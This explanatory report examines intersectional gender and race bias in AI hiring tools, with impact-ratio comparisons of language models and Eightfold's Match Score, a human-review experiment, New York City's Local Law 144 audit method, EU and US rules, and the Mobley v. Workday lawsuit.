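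The weights *w*ⱼ add up to one and are larger for positions with more applicants. The weighted average compares people only with others who applied for the same position, but still uses all the data. Opposite interactions in different positions would cancel out, so an auditor should also report how much the interaction varies between positions. Even this dataset is limited for the purpose, because only about 660 of the 1,746 positions had enough Black women for the analysis, and about 60% of applicants did not report their race.

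Reliance on one vendor can also lead to repeated rejection. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendations from the tool, a higher share than if each decision had been independent. In Kline and colleagues' experiment with 108 companies, repeated rejection was about as common as it would be if decisions were independent. If many employers used the same language model, a penalty for Black men could likewise affect the same people at each employer.

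### Language models on real applicants

In *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions*, Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues (2025) compared nine language models with Match Score, a scoring model sold by the hiring software company Eightfold. All four authors work for Eightfold, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

Anzenberg and colleagues used about 10,000 pairs of a real candidate and a job, from 2023 and 2024. The candidates had declared their gender, race or both, but the models did not see this information. Software had also removed names, locations and contact details from the resumes. The researchers counted a candidate as selected if a model's score was at or above that model's median.

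The table shows impact ratios for some of the 14 combined groups. Each ratio compares a group with the most-selected group for that model.

| Group | Match Score | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.915 | 0.884 | 0.887 |
| White women | 0.990 | 0.935 | 0.849 |
| Black men | 0.906 | 0.814 | 0.810 |
| Black women | 0.963 | 0.868 | 0.744 |
| Hispanic men | 0.917 | 0.894 | 0.738 |
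| Hispanic women | 1.000 | 0.957 | 0.675 |
| Asian men | 0.935 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Asian women | 0.907 | 0.967 | 0.935 |
| Native American men | 0.897 | 0.773 | 0.769 |
| Native American women | 0.989 | 0.814 | 0.673 |

For every language model, at least one combined gender and race group had a ratio below 0.8. The lowest ratios ranged from 0.603 for GPT-4.1 to 0.773 for GPT-4o. DeepSeek R1 would pass separate tests for gender and race, where its lowest ratios were 0.850 and 0.809, but its lowest ratio for a combined group was 0.620.

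The results for Black and White candidates show little sign of an interaction between gender and race. GPT-4o selected women more often than men, by 4.3 points among Black candidates and 4.1 points among White candidates. Llama 4 Maverick selected women less often than men, by 4.4 points among Black candidates and 2.6 points among White candidates. Of these four groups, GPT-4o selected Black men least often, and Llama selected Black women least often.

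Asian women did not share the advantage that GPT-4o gave White women. They scored 2.6 points below Asian men, an interaction of −6.7, and Match Score showed a similar interaction of −7.2. If the candidates were spread evenly over the 14 groups, each estimate would have a standard error of about 3.5 points, so the evidence is suggestive at best.

Eightfold's comparison also contains an inconsistency that favors its own product. The paper reports 0.906 as Match Score's lowest ratio for a combined group, but its detailed results show 0.897 for Native American men. GPT-4o's reported minimum of 0.773 is for that same group. If Native American men were left out for GPT-4o too, its minimum would rise to 0.814, above the threshold.

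Match Score was also better than the language models at predicting which candidates would succeed, for example by getting an on-site interview or an offer. It scored a randomly chosen successful candidate above an unsuccessful one about 85% of the time, compared with 77% for the best language models. However, if employers could see Match Score's ratings when choosing whom to interview, the ratings may have influenced those outcomes.

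Anzenberg and colleagues suggest that biases from pretraining explain the language models' disparities. Their test cannot establish this because real applicants differ in experience and education, and the comparison included no base models. The test also does not measure the effect of names, which the software had removed.

### Human review as a safeguard

Many employers have a person review a system's recommendations before rejecting anyone. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested how well people correct for biased recommendations. The 528 participants, recruited online, had four minutes to read five resumes for a job and choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were White men, and two were equally qualified Black, Asian or Hispanic men. The fifth was clearly unqualified. The analysis excluded rounds in which a participant chose him, so in every remaining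 round the participant chose two candidates from one group and one from the other.

The table shows results for high-status jobs, such as construction manager. The recommendations were simulated, but participants believed an AI system had made them.

| Recommendations | Share of recommendations favoring White men | Estimated chance that participants chose mostly White men |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
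| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately favored White men | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately favored the other group | 26% | 25% |
| Only White men | 100% | 90% |
| Only the other group | 0% | 9% |

The three embedding models from Wilson and Caliskan's 2024 experiment produced a moderate preference for White men when run again. Participants who saw recommendations with this bias reproduced it almost exactly. In some conditions, even those who considered the recommendations poor shifted toward them.

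The experiment probably exaggerates how readily people would follow a recommendation they disagreed with. The four main candidates were about equally qualified, so participants lost nothing by using the recommendation to break a tie. They might have resisted if the system had ranked a weak candidate above a strong one. Most participants were not experienced recruiters, although hiring experience made no clear difference.

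Wilson and colleagues included only male candidates, so the results cannot show whether people would follow a bias against Black women as readily as one against Black men.

Human review can't help applicants the reviewer never sees. The average pymetrics position received 2,404 applications, and Bommasani and colleagues think managers probably didn't look further at those the tool did not recommend. Even a reviewer who reads every resume would struggle to notice a bias as small as the one An and colleagues found in GPT-3.5.

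A stronger safeguard would be for reviewers to judge a random sample of applications before seeing any recommendation. The employer could then compare the reviewers' choices with the system's for each combination of gender and ethnicity. In this experiment, people showed no significant racial preference when they saw no recommendations, though that may not hold for every employer.

### How New York City measures combined groups

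New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires audits of some automated hiring tools. The employer must publish a summary with impact ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. If a tool produces scores, the auditor calculates each group's ratio by dividing the share of its members who score above the median for the whole sample by the highest share in any group.

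In this invented example, 500 of 1,000 applicants score above the median.

| Group | Applicants | Above the median | Rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 208 | 52% | 1.00 |
| White women | 300 | 156 | 52% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 0.77 |
| Black women | 200 | 96 | 48% | 0.92 |

The rate is 49.6% for all men and 50.4% for all women, a ratio of 0.98. The ratio for race is 0.87. The ratio for Black men is below 0.8, which can be seen only in the figures that combine gender and race. The law does not require auditors to calculate the interaction, but anyone can calculate it from the published rates. Here it is (48 − 40) − (52 − 52), or 8 points.

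Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so it allows the employer to keep using this tool. It also doesn't require the audit to report uncertainty, which can be large for small groups. With only 100 Black men, the 95% interval for their ratio runs from about 0.6 to 1.0. An auditor may also leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, which could exclude the combined groups that are hardest to study.

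Another weakness is that a vendor can pool data from several employers. Bommasani and colleagues note that the city's sample calculation also appears to merge all positions. Under that method, pymetrics would have passed the usual 0.8 test for all eight combinations in the earlier table, with a lowest ratio of 0.89, for Asian women.

Few employers seem to publish these audits. *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and others cited by Bommasani and colleagues, found audit reports from only 18 of 391 employers. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because employers have considerable discretion to decide whether it covers their software. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, but *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a state audit in December 2025 criticized the city's enforcement.

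### Federal and European rules

US federal guidelines do not require employers to compare combined groups. According to official guidance from 1979, a neutral selection procedure with no adverse impact by race or sex is unlikely to have an adverse impact on a subgroup, such as Black women. DeepSeek R1's results in the Eightfold comparison show that this assumption can be wrong. But the guidance adds that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup may suggest discrimination, which is closer to Crenshaw's position in her criticism of *DeGraffenreid*.

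Federal enforcement has also weakened. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* describes an April 2025 executive order directing federal agencies to stop using disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, regardless of intent. Applicants can still bring their own lawsuits.

The European Union's AI Act classifies recruitment software as high-risk. Among other things, it requires checks of training data for possible bias and human oversight by people aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The experiment by Wilson and colleagues suggests that this tendency is strong. The Act does not require impact ratios for combinations of gender and ethnicity.

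Bommasani and colleagues say the high-risk duties begin on August 2, 2026, the date in the Act's original timetable. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for hiring systems until as late as December 2027, so those duties may not begin in August 2026.

### The Workday case

*Mobley v. Workday* is testing whether a software vendor can be liable for discrimination in hiring. Derek Mobley and three other applicants allege that Workday's screening tools discriminated against them. The court has not decided whether the tools are biased.

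*California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026) describes how the case has expanded. Mobley's claims concerned race, age and disability, and in November 2025 he asked to add three more plaintiffs and claims about sex. On June 22, 2026, the judge allowed claims under California law to proceed. She dismissed FaithLinh Rowe's new claim of discrimination against Asian Americans because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. She did not rule on whether the claim had merit.

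The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that Workday opposed this on November 10. The company also asked the judge to break up a group of more than 15,000 people who had joined the age claim. A hearing on that request is set for March 9, 2027.

One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, compares a resume with a job posting. This task resembles the one in the embedding experiments, but the feature may not use a language model. Workday argues that it made none of the hiring decisions, and that the disputed features came from two companies, used different training data and depended on each employer's settings. If so, an average over all employers could hide differences between jobs, as it did with pymetrics.

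More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software. The company has tested it for bias, but the plaintiffs cannot see the data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that a judge ruled on May 29, 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the data, because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results. Even if Workday released the results, they would reveal an intersectional bias only if they included separate rates for groups such as Black women and Asian men.
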